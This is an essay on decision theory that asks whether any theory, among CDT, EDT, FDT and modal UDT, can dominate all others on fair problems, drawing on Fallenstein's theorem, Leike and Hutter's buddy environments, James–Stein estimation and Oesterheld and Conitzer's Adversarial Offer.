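The billion-dollar envelope pays agents for the theory they use, and the million-dollar envelope pays them for a choice in a different problem. An obvious response is to exclude such problems and compare theories only on fair ones. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view. They accept that no theory beats all others in every problem, but they think a general-purpose theory may match or beat every rival in fair problems, if somebody can define fairness precisely.

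In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone describes a plainly unfair problem called Discrimination. Omega sets out Newcomb's two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and holds $1 million otherwise. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can get $1,001,000. If Omega penalized CDT agents instead, the result would reverse, although neither theory would have changed its advice. The gap in winnings depends on which theory Omega penalizes and is no evidence about how well either theory makes decisions.

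### What may the payoff depend on?

On the narrowest definition, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's act. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, gives the example of paying $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y. His own, wider definition lets payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on her algorithm. It rules out a problem that pays an agent $10 if her reason for choosing X is that it comes first in the alphabet, but nothing if her reason is that she wants money.

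Parfit's hitchhiker is fair only if payoffs are allowed to depend on an agent's policy. An agent left in the desert never gets the chance to pay or refuse, so her payoff depends on what the driver thinks she would do. Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor is fair only if we compare average payoffs, because two one-boxers can leave with different amounts when the predictor misjudges one of them.

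Yudkowsky and Soares add two conditions. The agent's beliefs must be accurate, and the outcome must depend only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The quoted restriction excludes the million-dollar envelope and helps with a worry that a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* raised. A decision theory is a strategy for responding to decision tasks, so a predictor who simulates an agent in enough different tasks can work out which theory she follows. If payoffs may depend on all those responses, they can penalise agents for following a particular theory even if the problem doesn't name it. A response to one problem usually reveals much less about which theory the agent follows.

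| Problem | Fair if only the act may count? | Fair if predictions and policies in the same problem may count too? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for X, nothing for Y | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | Yes, since act and prediction always match | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | No | Yes |
| Million-dollar envelope | No | No |
| Discrimination | No | No |

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Newcomb's problem passes the wider test, but causal decision theorists have long complained that it is unfair to them. Their complaint is a response to an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. One-boxers leave with far more money on average, everyone knows this in advance, and everyone in the example wants only money. If taking both boxes is the rational choice, why do two-boxers end up so much poorer?

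Lewis answered, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper had before him, that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. Joyce later made the point by comparing the agents' options. A typical one-boxer faces a full box, so she can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she takes the smaller amount. A typical two-boxer faces an empty box and takes $1,000 rather than nothing. The one-boxer ends up richer because she had better options, even though she passed up an extra $1,000.

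The smoking lesion case gives this reply much of its appeal. In that imaginary world, people who don't smoke live longer on average because fewer of them have the lesion. A smoker who asked herself "why ain'cha healthy?" would be making a mistake, since giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. According to the causal theorist, one-boxing is the same mistake, because leaving the $1,000 behind cannot fill the other box.

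Yudkowsky and Soares try to break the analogy by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments: one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and reject the second, because it does nothing for her health. So by CDT's own standards, the predictor responds to something about the agent that has no effect on the lesion.

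A causal theorist can agree that it would be good to become a one-boxer before the prediction and still deny that this makes one-boxing rational afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents need a commitment device to get what FDT agents get without one.

They also reject the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that some problems do reward bad theories, as when a predictor pays only agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But we already know from other problems that choosing alphabetically is a bad rule. Whether one-boxing is irrational is still in dispute, so a causal theorist can't assume that it is in order to discount the one-boxers' winnings. The predictor also rewards one-boxing however an agent arrives at it, and an agent has a say in what she does even if she may have none in which decision procedure she runs.

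The causal theorist's reply is harder to use in another case, Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The man can buy a coin that Death can't predict for $1. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to him. A CDT agent declines. He holds Death's location fixed when he compares the cities, so at least one city always seems to offer a 50% chance or better without paying for the coin. Yet he also believes that Death will find him whichever city he picks. His options were no worse than those of an FDT agent, who would buy the coin.

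### When does the environment begin?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that FDT agents do better. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where an agent gets more by following CDT whatever she sees. If she sees the million, she gets $1,001,000 by following CDT and $1,000,000 by following FDT. If she sees that the box is empty, she gets $1,000 by following CDT and nothing by following FDT.

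The blackmail case in Yudkowsky and Soares has the same structure. It resembles the case of the blackmailed trading program, but the threatened damage is $1,000,000, the payment is $1,000, and the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while being the kind of agent who pays costs $1,000. FDT agents refuse, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

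| Where the comparison starts | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, before a 99% accurate prediction | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes, agent sees the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes, agent sees an empty box | $1,000 | $0 |
| Blackmail, before the prediction | −$1,000 | −$900 |
| Blackmail, after the letter arrives | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

CDT wins every row that starts after the prediction and loses both rows that start before it. These figures are consistent because CDT and FDT agents end up in the later rows at different rates. An FDT agent sees the million 99% of the time and almost never gets a blackmail letter. We can't use fairness to choose between the starting points, because both versions pass the wider test. The payoff depends on the policy if we start before the prediction, and only on the act if we start after it, since the contents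 of the boxes are then part of the background.

Schwarz thinks the earlier starting point answers a different question, about what an engineer should build if she wants an agent to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. He finds that question sensible, but he doesn't think its answer tells an agent what to do once a blackmail letter has arrived, because the agent can then no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

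He also points out that the engineer has other ways to get the same behaviour. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent who cares only about herself confesses. If she cares about her twin's years in prison as much as her own, she stays silent, because silence leads to a combined two years if the twin is silent and ten if the twin confesses, while confessing leads to ten either way. This is a good reply to the suggestion that evolution should have produced FDT agents. It is weaker as a way to rank the theories, because an agent with different utilities faces a different decision problem.

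Schwarz's sharpest case against FDT is called Procreation. An agent is sure that having children would make her miserable, though she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father takes her existence as given, stays childless and lives a better life.

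This problem seems fair even on the narrow definition. The father made his choice long ago, and any agent in this position is better off without children, whatever theory she follows. FDT's defenders can answer that its followers couldn't have gained from different advice, since most of them would then never have been born. TDT had the same defence against Omega's simulations. The defence doesn't change who has the better life, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares had written that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival.

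### Fallenstein's theorem

A general result makes it unnecessary to settle the Procreation case. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's informal argument into a theorem. It applies to every decision theory that can be expressed in a certain formal language, under one precise definition of fairness.

For any theory T, we can construct a problem in which whoever sets the payoffs works out what T would do in that same problem and compares it with what the agent does. The agent gets the second-best outcome if she does what T would do, and the best outcome if she does anything else. T's followers always do what T would do, so they always get the second-best outcome. The problem is fair in the sense that the agent's reasons don't affect her payoff, since a rival who happens to take T's action also gets the second-best outcome. Skalse's construction is similar, but here the agent's reward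 comes purely from differing from T.

The description is circular, because the problem depends on T's action and T's action depends on the problem. Fallenstein uses provability logic to show that the circle does no harm. In this logic, □φ means that Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers) proves φ. The rules for □ make up a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. The ingredients are as follows:

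- An agent is a list of formulas A = (A₁, …, Aₘ), exactly one of which is true. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.
- A problem P(a) is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome from best to worst, with a slot a for the agent's action.
- A theory T(u) is a list of formulas, one for each action, with a slot u for the outcome. The slot may appear only inside a □.

The restriction on theories reflects a difference between agents and their environments. An environment can run an agent's program to see what it does. If the agent also ran the environment's program, neither program would finish, so the agent has to prove things about the environment instead. Under this restriction, every theory has exactly one action and one outcome in every problem, up to provable equivalence, and these are the solutions of A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A).

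A problem is extensional if agents who take the same action get the same outcome:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

It is provably extensional if GL proves this formula. To build the problem that defeats T, let F₁(a, b) be ¬(a ↔ b) and let F₂(a, b) be a ↔ b. An agent gets the best outcome if its action a differs from b, and the second-best if a matches b. No other outcome ever occurs. Then find B such that B ↔ T(F(B, B)), and define the problem as P(a) = F(a, B).

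Since P(B) is F(B, B), B is what T does in P, and T gets the second-best outcome. A rival that takes action 2 when T takes action 1, and action 1 otherwise, gets the best outcome. GL can prove that P is extensional because a never appears inside a □. So no modal theory, meaning one that this language can express, is best over all provably extensional problems. This form of fairness therefore doesn't restore a winner.

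Once T's action is settled, the problem is ordinary. If T takes action 1, then action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and every other action leads to the best. These payoffs are no stranger than offering $10 for X and nothing for Y. Even a theory that always takes action 2, without any reasoning, would get the best outcome.

A narrower definition of fairness might exclude these problems too, and drnickbone invited proposals for one. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent. They think it is unfair to compare Fiona with Carl, a CDT agent, in this game, and that we should instead compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. But they don't know a general way to convert a problem aimed at one theory into a matching problem for another. Such a comparison also wouldn't test dominance,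 which requires both theories to face the same environment.

### Adding true axioms

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about modal UDT, a version of UDT that Vladimir Slepnev formulated in provability logic. Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks each action in order. As soon as it can prove "if I take action i, I get outcome j", it takes action i. If no such proof exists, it takes action 1. To know when no proof exists, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end.

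In its own diagonal problem with two actions, modal UDT can prove that either action would bring it the second-best outcome, since whatever it does is what modal UDT does. It can't prove that either action brings the best outcome, so it takes action 1. Another version of modal UDT has an extra axiom, the true statement that action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and action 2 to the best. This version takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

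The same method works for every provably extensional problem. In such a problem, each action i leads to the same outcome f(i), whichever agent takes it. Let φ be the finite list of true statements "action i leads to outcome f(i)". Modal UDT can use PA + φ to prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better outcome than that. If it did, it would take that action and, because its axioms are true, get an outcome that no agent can get.

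For every provably fair problem, some set of extra axioms makes modal UDT optimal. No single set works for all of them, because each resulting version of modal UDT has its own diagonal problem, where another theory again does better. The patched theories X, X+ and X++ followed the same pattern.

A commenter on Fallenstein's theorem thought UDT's original defeat was less damaging than it looked. The rival has to work out what UDT does before choosing, so it has to think for strictly longer and unsurprisingly does better. A UDT agent that was told the rival's decision could do just as well. On this view, the rival's advantage comes from having more information rather than from choosing more wisely.

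Fallenstein's follow-up, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, confirms part of this. In any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms are strong enough to prove the rival's action and outcome. A commenter added that nobody needs to tailor the axioms to each problem, because a sufficiently strong statement from a single series is enough for any modal problem and rival. The series starts with PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and continues with stronger statements such as ¬□□⊥, which rules out PA proving its own inconsistency.

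The complaint about thinking time is reasonable when the rival wins by working out T's action. It doesn't apply to the theory that always takes action 2, which does no thinking and still wins. That theory is merely lucky, but dominance depends only on payoffs, not on how an agent gets them.

### Predictors who need a proof

Modal UDT's optimality depends on the environment running the agent and responding to what it does. Some predictors reason about agents without running them. Suppose a predictor rewards an agent only if she can prove that the agent will take some action a. Two agents may both take a but get different outcomes because she can prove it for only one of them, so the problem need not be extensional. It is hard to say whether it meets Yudkowsky's definition, because the predictor cares only about what the agent will do, but the agent's algorithm affects whether a proof exists.

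No modal theory succeeds in both of the following universes:

- In U₁, the outcome is good if and only if □(the agent takes a).
- In U₂, the outcome is good if and only if □(the agent does not take a).

Each universe is easy on its own. An agent who always takes a succeeds in U₁, and one who never takes a succeeds in U₂. Suppose a modal theory T succeeded in both. PA would then prove that T takes a in U₁ and that it doesn't take a in U₂. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and every statement beginning with □ would be true. A modal theory depends on its universe only through such statements, so it would do the same thing in both:

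□⊥ → (T takes a in U₁ ↔ T takes a in U₂).

PA can prove this conditional. If it could also prove that T acts differently in the two universes, it could prove that □⊥ is false, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent. So T fails in at least one of the universes.

In one respect this result is worse than Fallenstein's, because the same two problems, U₁ and U₂, defeat every modal theory, and neither was built from the output of a particular theory. But the result relies heavily on the restriction to modal theories. An ordinary program could read the description of the universe, see which action the predictor rewards, and take it. PA could prove what such a program would do in each case, and the program would succeed in both.

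Modal UDT can also do badly in a single problem of this kind. Suppose action 2 always leads to the middle one of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. An agent who always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT searches for proofs in PA and finds one showing that if it takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets the middle one. The proof is valid, but it seems a poor guide to what would happen if modal UDT took action 1. Modal UDT apparently could have done better here by acting differently, which was not true in the diagonal problem.

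### The $9 rock

The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes a simpler argument against a universal winner, using a bargaining game without formal logic. LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes FDT and UDT. In the game, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing.

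Suppose an agent plays this game against an LDT agent. If she is also an LDT agent, the players are in identical positions and share at most $10, so she can expect at most $5. If a rock with "$9" painted on it takes her place, the rock's number is fixed, so according to the post the LDT opponent does best by naming $1, and the rock "gets" $9.

To cover every agent X, the post asks how X plays against the $9 rock:

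| X's play against the $9 rock | Environment in which X loses | X's average | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names $1 | A game against X | At most $5 | $9, for a $9 rock |
| Sometimes names more than $1 | A game against a $9 rock | Less than $1 | $1, for a $1 rock |

One of the two rows must apply to X, so no agent does as well as every rival in both environments. LDT agents may belong in the second row. A commenter pointed to a proposal by Yudkowsky in which an agent accepts an unfair split only some of the time, so that the other player gains nothing by demanding one. For example, the agent might name $1 against a demand for $9 with a probability just below five ninths. The other player would then average slightly less than $5. But against a real $9 rock, the agent would average less than 56 cents, while a $1 rock would get the full dollar.

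The commenters mostly argued about fairness. One objected that an opponent who gives in to a rock, but not to an agent who decides to act like one, is responding to the agent's algorithm. The post does describe LDT this way, saying that an agent who turned herself into a $9 rock, or built a robot that always names $9, would get nothing, and that "only a truly natural $9 rock can win". The poster replied that if a game against an LDT agent is unfair, then LDT agents shouldn't count as fair agents either, and compared calling LDT the best theory for fair problems to calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises.

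The objection seems right about the opponent in the post, who treats two players differently even though both will certainly name $9. But the proof still works if X gives in to anyone who will predictably name $9, for whatever reason. The payoff then depends only on what the other player does or will predictably do, so the game is fair by the wider definition. X still can't average more than $5 against itself, and the rock still gets $9.

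A commenter replied to the poster that having an agent play against her own copy is a reasonable problem. In that game a $9 rock gets nothing, because two demands for $9 add up to $18, and an LDT agent probably gets $5. This is close to the kind of conversion Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for, since each agent faces an opponent like herself. The game is fair and LDT does well in it, but adding it to the list doesn't remove the game against X.

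## When does dominance rule a decision theory out?

Fallenstein's theorem and the $9 rock show that no theory is best, even over fair problems. Dominance might still be useful for eliminating theories. If one theory weakly dominates another, an agent who cares only about payoffs has little reason to follow the dominated one. How many theories this eliminates depends on the list of environments and on what the agent knows about them. In statistics, dominance eliminated a standard method that had seemed impossible to improve.

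### Estimating ten numbers

Statisticians compare decision rules, which turn data into an estimate or some other action. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. States correspond to environments, and low risk corresponds to a high payoff. Statisticians call an undominated rule admissible. The statistician sees the data but not the true state, so her rule is like an untold policy.

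Suppose a statistician wants to estimate ten unknown numbers θ₁, …, θ₁₀ and has one measurement of each, y₁, …, y₁₀. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and her loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. The obvious rule is to estimate each θᵢ by its measurement yᵢ. Each squared error then averages 1, so the risk (expected loss) is 10 whatever the true values are.

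In 1956, Charles Stein showed that the obvious rule is inadmissible whenever there are three or more numbers to estimate. In 1961, he and Willard James published an explicit rule that beats it. For ten numbers, the James–Stein rule multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements. If S is 20, each estimate is 0.6 times its measurement. Shrinking helps because noise makes S larger, on average, than the sum of the squared true values.

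To find the rule's risk, we expand its total squared error:

Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)² − 16 Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)yᵢ/S + 64/S.

The first term averages 10. By a property of the normal distribution known as Stein's identity, Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)yᵢ/S has the same average as 8/S. Writing E(1/S) for the average of 1/S, the risk is

10 − 128 E(1/S) + 64 E(1/S) = 10 − 64 E(1/S).

This risk is always below 10, so the James–Stein rule strictly dominates the obvious one. If all the true values are zero, E(1/S) is 1/8 and the risk is 2. The risk is about 6.2 if every true value is 1, and about 9.94 if every true value is 10.

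The ten quantities can be unrelated. Shrinking reduces the total error on average, but it can make some individual estimates worse. If one true value is large and the other nine are zero, shrinking makes the estimate of the large one less accurate on average. A statistician who needed that number in particular would have a different loss function, under which the James–Stein rule would not dominate.

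She also can't use dominance to pick a unique replacement for the obvious rule. Shrinking the measurements towards any other fixed point also dominates it, and two such rules don't dominate each other because each does best when the true values are at its own point. The James–Stein rule is itself inadmissible. Its multiplier is negative when S is below 8, and replacing negative multipliers with zero lowers the risk, although the improved rule is still inadmissible.

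An admissible rule can still be terrible. A statistician who ignores the data and always estimates zero has a risk of 1,000 if every true value is 10, but no rule dominates hers. To match her risk of zero when all the true values are zero, another rule would have to estimate zero practically every time.

### Undominated options and beliefs

Her rule makes sense for somebody who is certain that all ten values are zero. Abraham Wald, who founded this branch of statistics in the 1940s, showed that the connection is general. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it, so that a statistician loses nothing by ignoring the outsiders. A Bayes rule minimises average risk under some prior, which is a probability distribution over the states. Wald showed that, under broad conditions, the Bayes rules and their limits form a complete class. If there are only finitely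 many states and randomised rules are allowed, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. (Limits can be inadmissible. The obvious rule for ten numbers is a limit of Bayes rules under ever flatter priors.)

Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove a similar result for economic choices. Their result covers a finite set of options and a set of situations, such as the beliefs an agent might hold. The set of situations must be convex, meaning that it includes every average of its members, and utility must be linear in the situation. Beliefs about a fixed list of possibilities meet both conditions. An option is optimal in some situation if no other option, and no random mixture of other options, weakly dominates it. Conversely, an option is not weakly dominated if it is optimal for a belief that gives every possibility some weight.

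Theories A, C and D from the earlier invented example show why mixtures matter. Their payoffs in E1 and E2 are (10, 2), (4, 9) and (6, 5). No single theory dominates D, but a coin toss between A and C does. If E1 has probability p and E2 has probability 1 − p, A averages 2 + 8p, C averages 9 − 5p and D averages 5 + p. D is at least as good as A only if p is at most 3/7, and at least as good as C only if p is at least 2/3. No value of p meets both conditions, so no belief makes D optimal.

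The proof starts with an option x that is not optimal in any situation. For each situation, Cheng and Börgers list how far every other option is ahead of x or behind it. These lists form a convex set, and each contains at least one positive number, since x would otherwise be optimal. A separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat surface separates this set from the region where no number is positive. The slope of the surface gives the weights for a mixture of the other options that dominates x.

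These results leave an agent with many options unless she has a particular belief. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, accepts this. He considers an agent who knows what she wants to maximise but not the actual state of nature. If she has no probabilities for the states, he thinks the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid weakly dominated actions. If she has probabilities and uses them, she should also avoid stochastically dominated actions. One action stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed each payoff level, and more likely to exceed some level. Manski regards any choice that passes these tests as rational.

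Manski's example is a farmer who can plant corn, plant soy or leave a field fallow. Either crop costs 1 to grow. The corn harvest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the soy harvest anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The farmer knows only that corn will sell for between 2 and 4 per unit, and soy for between 2 and 3. Soy usually makes a profit and never makes a loss, since even the smallest harvest sold at the lowest price covers its cost. The farmer should therefore not leave the field fallow. Corn can lose the whole cost of 1 but can also earn as much as 3, which soy can't. Manski thinks the farmer could rationally plant either crop.

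The usual argument for maximising expected utility instead relies on axioms about consistency across many hypothetical choices. Manski replies that the farmer has to make only the choice in front of him. In Manski's example with three fields, corn earns 2 in one state and −1 in the other, soy earns the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. The farmer can choose corn or soy for the first field, soy or fallow for the second, and corn or fallow for the third. Choosing corn, soy and fallow earns 1 in both states, and no plan guarantees more, even though the choices look inconsistent because he picks corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn.

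Manski is writing about acts, and the farmer's choice of crop doesn't influence the weather or the world market. If we extend his principle to decision theories, anyone may reasonably follow any undominated theory. That would be useful advice if few theories were undominated.

### Every policy is undominated

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considers a learning agent who repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward. She knows that her environment belongs to a certain class, but not which member it is. She gives every environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν) and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises the weighted average payoff Σ w(ν)V(ν). Hutter proves that no policy dominates hers.

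If an agent gives every environment a positive weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of payoffs, no other policy dominates hers. A dominating policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher than hers, which is impossible. The proof fails if she gives some environment zero weight, because a rival might beat her only there, which wouldn't raise its weighted sum above hers.

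Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Meeting this condition was one of the main points in favour of AIXI, his theoretical model of an agent that uses a prior over all computable environments. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the class of environments contains all computable ones, no policy is dominated, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including those that ignore all evidence.

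Their proof uses what they call buddy environments, which reward one policy and punish its rivals. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a policy Q dominates a policy P. Since Q earns more than P somewhere, there must be a sequence of actions, observations and rewards that both policies can produce, after which they act differently while there is still reward to be won. Call this history h, and let α be the action P takes next.
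2. Construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does. If her next action is α, she gets a reward of 1 in every round from then on. If it is anything else, she gets 0 from then on.
3. P and Q earn the same rewards during h. Afterwards P earns the maximum and Q earns nothing, so P does better than Q in this environment.
4. A short program containing h and α can run this environment, even if no program can compute P. The environment is therefore in the class, and Q doesn't dominate P after all.

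*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) extends the argument to policies that choose actions at random. If Q dominated P, there would be a history after which P was more likely than Q to take some action α, and an environment that rewarded α at that point would favour P. A buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states, so removing complicated environments from the class doesn't bring dominance back.

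### Ten rounds with two actions

A small example shows dominance appearing and disappearing. An agent chooses between actions *a* and *b* in each of ten rounds, and earns 0 or 1 per round. In one environment, *a* always pays 1 and *b* pays nothing, while in another it is the other way round. Consider four policies:

- Always *a*.
- Always *b*.
- Learner starts with *a*, repeats an action that paid, and switches after one that didn't.
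- Contrarian starts with *a*, switches after an action that paid, and repeats one that didn't.

In these two environments, Learner earns 10 and 9, Always *a* earns 10 and 0, and Contrarian earns 1 and 0. Learner weakly dominates Always *a* and strictly dominates Contrarian, as common sense would suggest. Learner does not dominate Always *b*, which earns 10 in the environment that rewards *b*, where Learner earns 9.

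We can now add a buddy environment for each of the losers, Always *a* and Contrarian. If the first *a* earns nothing, Always *a* tries it again and Learner switches. So in the first buddy environment, the first round pays nothing, and the remaining nine rounds pay 1 each only if the second action is *a*. Contrarian and Learner choose different second actions if the first *a* pays. So in the second buddy environment, the first round pays 1 whatever the agent does, and the remaining nine pay 1 each only if the second action is *b*.

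| | *a* pays | *b* pays | First buddy | Second buddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Always *b* | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Learner | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Told which environment it is | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

None of the first four policies dominates another any more. Even Contrarian, which drops whatever works, is undominated.

Neither buddy environment contains a predictor or inspects the agent's reasoning. The payoffs depend only on her actions, so these environments are fair even on the narrow definition. Limiting the comparison to fair problems therefore doesn't help here either.

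The buddy environments are unusual in that one action settles all the later rewards. Dominance can rule out more policies when agents can recover from their mistakes. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward per round approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. Some classes allow this, including ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always get back to any situation she has left. If we compare long-run averages, a self-optimizing policy weakly dominates every policy that keeps falling short of the best average in some environment. In the example without the buddy environments, Learner loses at most one round to ignorance, which becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows, so in the long run Learner also dominates Always *b*.

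### Ignorance and self-reference

As the last row of the table shows, an agent who is told which environment she is in can earn the highest payoff in every column. The same holds for Leike and Hutter's whole class of environments. Under their assumptions, each environment has an optimal policy, so a theory that takes a description of the environment as input and returns that policy would be best. Hutter calls such a policy infeasible because its follower would have to know the environment in advance. But CDT, EDT and FDT, as philosophers usually discuss them, do take that description as input. Leike and Hutter's theorem is about policies that don't receive this description, so it doesn't show that every decision theory is undominated.

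Dominance is a strict test when agents know their environments and nothing in those environments refers to the decision theories themselves. A theory that picks a suboptimal policy in even one environment is then weakly dominated by a theory that always picks an optimal one.

Diagonal problems are different because knowing the environment doesn't help. In Skalse's problem for FDT, an FDT agent takes the transparent box with $1,000, although she can work out that the opaque box holds $2,000. If the same two boxes came with a description that just listed the same amounts, she would take the opaque box and get $2,000. In the diagonal problem, however, the boxes' contents depend on what FDT permits.

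More information would therefore fix the first kind of failure but not the second. With it, Contrarian's follower could stop being contrarian at the right moments. FDT's follower already has all the information there is, so she would need a different theory, and that theory would have its own diagonal problem.

### Losing money voluntarily

If no theory can get the highest payoff everywhere, we might instead require only that an agent not voluntarily lose money, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest. An agent does this if she ends up poorer, at least on average, when she could have walked away and lost nothing. Paying agents according to their theory doesn't by itself produce such losses. Even in her own diagonal problem, an FDT agent gets $1,000.

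Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that voluntary losses also matter more in practice. If CDT agents reliably hand over money, other people have a reason to seek them out. A causal theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem, by contrast, because she will probably never face it.

Their main example is Adversarial Offer, the sale of two $1 boxes in which the seller puts $3 in each box she predicts the buyer won't take, and is right 75% of the time. These are the buyer's gains and losses for each prediction:

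| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the CDT buyer's probabilities for the three predictions. He thinks box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is a half or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and buys it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of being full, so his average gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. As soon as he has paid, he too expects this loss. An EDT buyer takes the link between choice and prediction into account from the start and buys nothing.

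Dominance among acts helps explain the mistake. Neither purchase dominates walking away, but a fair coin toss between the boxes strictly dominates it, averaging $0.50, $0.50 and $2 in the three columns. Cheng and Börgers's theorem then implies that walking away can't be optimal for any fixed belief about the prediction. A CDT buyer holds that belief fixed, so he always buys, even though walking away is the only deterministic choice that doesn't lose money on average.

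A second version makes the loss certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer can't commit himself on Monday to buying nothing, and he expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers was open to him throughout and would have cost him nothing in every state, so it strictly dominates what he did.

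### Replies on behalf of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal theorist might give, including that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller makes 5.5 cents on average. People are often that predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

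The buyer could try to make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but CDT doesn't require this, because a CDT agent always values at least one box as highly as the toss. He is willing to toss only if he values the boxes equally, and he would never do it if he settles ties alphabetically. Adding a cent to one box may be enough to break the tie.

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so it is unfair to test it on them. This is hard to accept from a causal theorist who uses Newcomb's problem to show what is distinctive about CDT, since these cases are so similar to Newcomb's problem.

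A better defence is that a CDT agent's view of what to do can reasonably change over time. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, she would pay to commit herself to one-boxing. Afterwards she takes both boxes, because she can no longer influence the prediction. EDT agents change their minds similarly when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction is already in place on Monday and the buyer learns nothing new about it before the sale.

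A causal theorist could instead revise CDT. Ratificationism doesn't help unless the buyer has an unpredictable coin, because without one no option is ratifiable. If the buyer knew he would take box 1, he would prefer box 2, and if he knew he would walk away, he would prefer to buy. A version of CDT that chooses a whole policy on Monday would refuse to pay the $0.20, but it would still buy a box in the original one-step sale.

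The most promising revision lets the buyer use more than one probability distribution. He might use one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the lower of its two expected payoffs. He would then decline to buy a box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Manski's standard also permits him to decline, since it rules out an action only if another single action dominates it and doesn't require maximizing expected utility. So although Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, it doesn't refute two-boxing. The loss comes from treating the prediction as fixed, as CDT does, while also maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution.

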